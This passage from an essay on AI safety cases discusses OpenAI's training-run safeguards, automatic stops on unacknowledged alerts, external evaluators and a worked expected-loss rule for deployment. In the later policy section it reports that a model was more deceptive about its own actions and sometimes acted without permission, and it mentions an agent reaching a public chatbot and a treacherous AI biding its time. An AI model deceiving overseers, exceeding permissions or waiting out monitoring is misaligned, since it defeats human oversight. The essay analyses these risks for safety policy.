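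Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) aim for what they call indefeasible confidence, which no new information would overturn. They pursue it by checking the logic of the case, estimating probabilities, having people argue against it, and examining the risks that remain. In practice, though, people can only establish that they can't imagine any information that would change their minds. They are still in the position of an analyst who finds no hole, although they have looked much harder and left a record that others can attack.

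### OpenAI's guidelines

In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for applying the idea to reinforcement learning, the training stage where a model tries tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run on a frontier model. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

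OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, managing training runs and investigating incidents. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each review the safety case, and any of them could veto the run. A run would also stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time. OpenAI also asks for dissents written beforehand that describe how the run might go wrong, a practice similar in spirit to eliminative argumentation.

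A stop that nobody has to approve is useful against problems nobody has listed, because it can work even if no one foresaw the cause of the alert. However, it only works if the monitoring system detects something. The guidelines are also narrow in scope. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they do not cover the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company.

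thezvi thinks that carrying them out in full would be a great improvement, but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. One of his worries is what he calls "the enumeration pattern", the reliance on lists. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even when the safeguards block it or the model abandons it. That would help with unlisted holes, because a blocked attempt reveals that the adversary has a motive, and people can learn this without knowing which route it will try next.

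By 18 November, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing its releases. It did not publish figures that would let outsiders judge how much the delay had improved safety.

### A decision with numbers

No safety case brings the chance of a hole to zero, so the developer has to compare the remaining risk with the benefit of going ahead. Let *B* be the benefit of deploying a system, *L* the loss if an adversary uses a hole in it, and *r* the chance that this happens. If the benefit arrives either way, deploying is worthwhile on average when

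*B* > *r* × *L*, or equivalently *r* < *B* / *L*.

Suppose a new payment system could earn a company £10 million in the next year. One good reviewer has found no hole in it, and *r* is 15%, as in the earlier example of a clean review.

In one version, a theft costs £40 million, and the company then repairs the hole and carries on. In the other, the theft destroys the company, which is worth £1 billion. The company could also wait a year for a second, fully independent review, which would lower *r* to about 3.5% but cost the year's £10 million.

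| | Company recovers | Company is destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Average result of deploying now | gain of £4 million | loss of £140 million |
| Highest acceptable *r* | 25% | 1% |
| Average theft losses avoided by a second review | £4.6 million | £115 million |

The reviewer, the thief and the hole are the same in both columns. A company that can recover should deploy now, since the second review would cost more than it saves. The other company should wait for the second review, but even then an *r* of 3.5% is too high. A third independent review would bring *r* down to about 0.7%, which is low enough. But if one in ten holes is a kind that no human reviewer would find, *r* stays above 8% however many people review the system. The first company could accept that risk, but the second could never deploy on the basis of reviews alone and would need some other way to reduce the risk or the loss.

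The formula also leaves out a benefit of recovery. A company that survives a theft learns where the hole was, so *r* falls the following year.

A small trial can sometimes turn a fatal loss into a recoverable one. If the company sends a twentieth of its payments through the new system, it earns £0.5 million and risks £2 million, for an average gain of £0.2 million. This assumes that the thief can't get from the trial system to the rest. If a successful thief had more than about a 1 in 750 chance of reaching the rest and destroying the company, the trial would lose money on average. A patient thief might also ignore the trial and wait for the full system, as Bostrom's treacherous AI would.

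Some developers already treat irreversible losses differently from reversible ones. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes "instantaneous or irremediable" harm among its criteria for which dangers to prepare for in advance. thezvi draws a similar line for accidents during training. He would accept some interference with other people's systems if OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and did, but not if the interference could wreck the internet.

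For human extinction, *L* has no market price. If someone treats it as infinite, any *r* above zero is too high, so the rule forbids every act that could conceivably end the world. If *L* is very large but finite, the rule gives a usable threshold, but people will disagree about its value, partly because they disagree about how much future generations count.

### Three policies

Yudkowsky and Soares think that *r* is close to 1 and that nobody could recover from the loss, so they want a halt. People would then go without whatever more advanced AI would have provided in the meantime, including treatments for people who will die without them. Governments would also have to enforce the ban for as long as the danger lasted. If it collapsed after ten years, the leading developer might be whoever had cheated most. Researchers would have had those ten years to work on safety, but without more capable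 systems to study.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for slower development with outside evaluators working inside the companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he had already proposed requiring qualified third parties to test models for dangers including loss of control, and letting a government agency block or withdraw a model, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. This policy is meant to give more people time to look for a hole that may exist even though no one has found it.

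It also causes delay, which falls most heavily on the developers who comply. InfoCom reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, which is short compared with the years that cryptographers spend on a cipher. The evaluators may also see less than they need. Anthropic pledged to give outsiders the same access as employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

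The remaining policy is to continue development and correct faults as they appear. OpenAI's conduct in the autumn of 2026 is a partial example. After its agent reached the public chatbot, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed it was more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead without permission. In both cases, people noticed the fault while they could still act on it.

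Under this policy, however, somebody has to suffer the faults that developers don't catch in time, as Hugging Face did in July. That may be acceptable while each failure is limited and developers learn from it how to prevent the next one, but the policy doesn't work if nobody can recover from the first failure.

Supporters of continued development have a good objection to the other two policies, which is that the smarter-adversary argument includes no standard for when a safeguard is good enough. A cleverer opponent might always find another way in, so a halt justified only by that possibility would never end, and neither would the evaluators' work.

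The objection is correct that the argument concerns only the strength of evidence and doesn't settle how much risk to accept. The people making the decision have to choose the stopping point themselves. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* how company policies state in advance when a developer will halt because its protections are inadequate. A fixed test prevents a developer from lowering the standard just before a launch and a critic from raising it after every success. But METR also notes that companies may revise these policies, so a test that only the developer controls can still change.

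Supporters of a halt can reply that nobody knows *r* for a superintelligence well enough to say that any present safeguard passes. They would then have to say what evidence could persuade them to end the halt. By contrast, Altman and Brockman suggest that the test at the first capability limit should be whether developers can reliably monitor the model, but they leave open who would enforce it.
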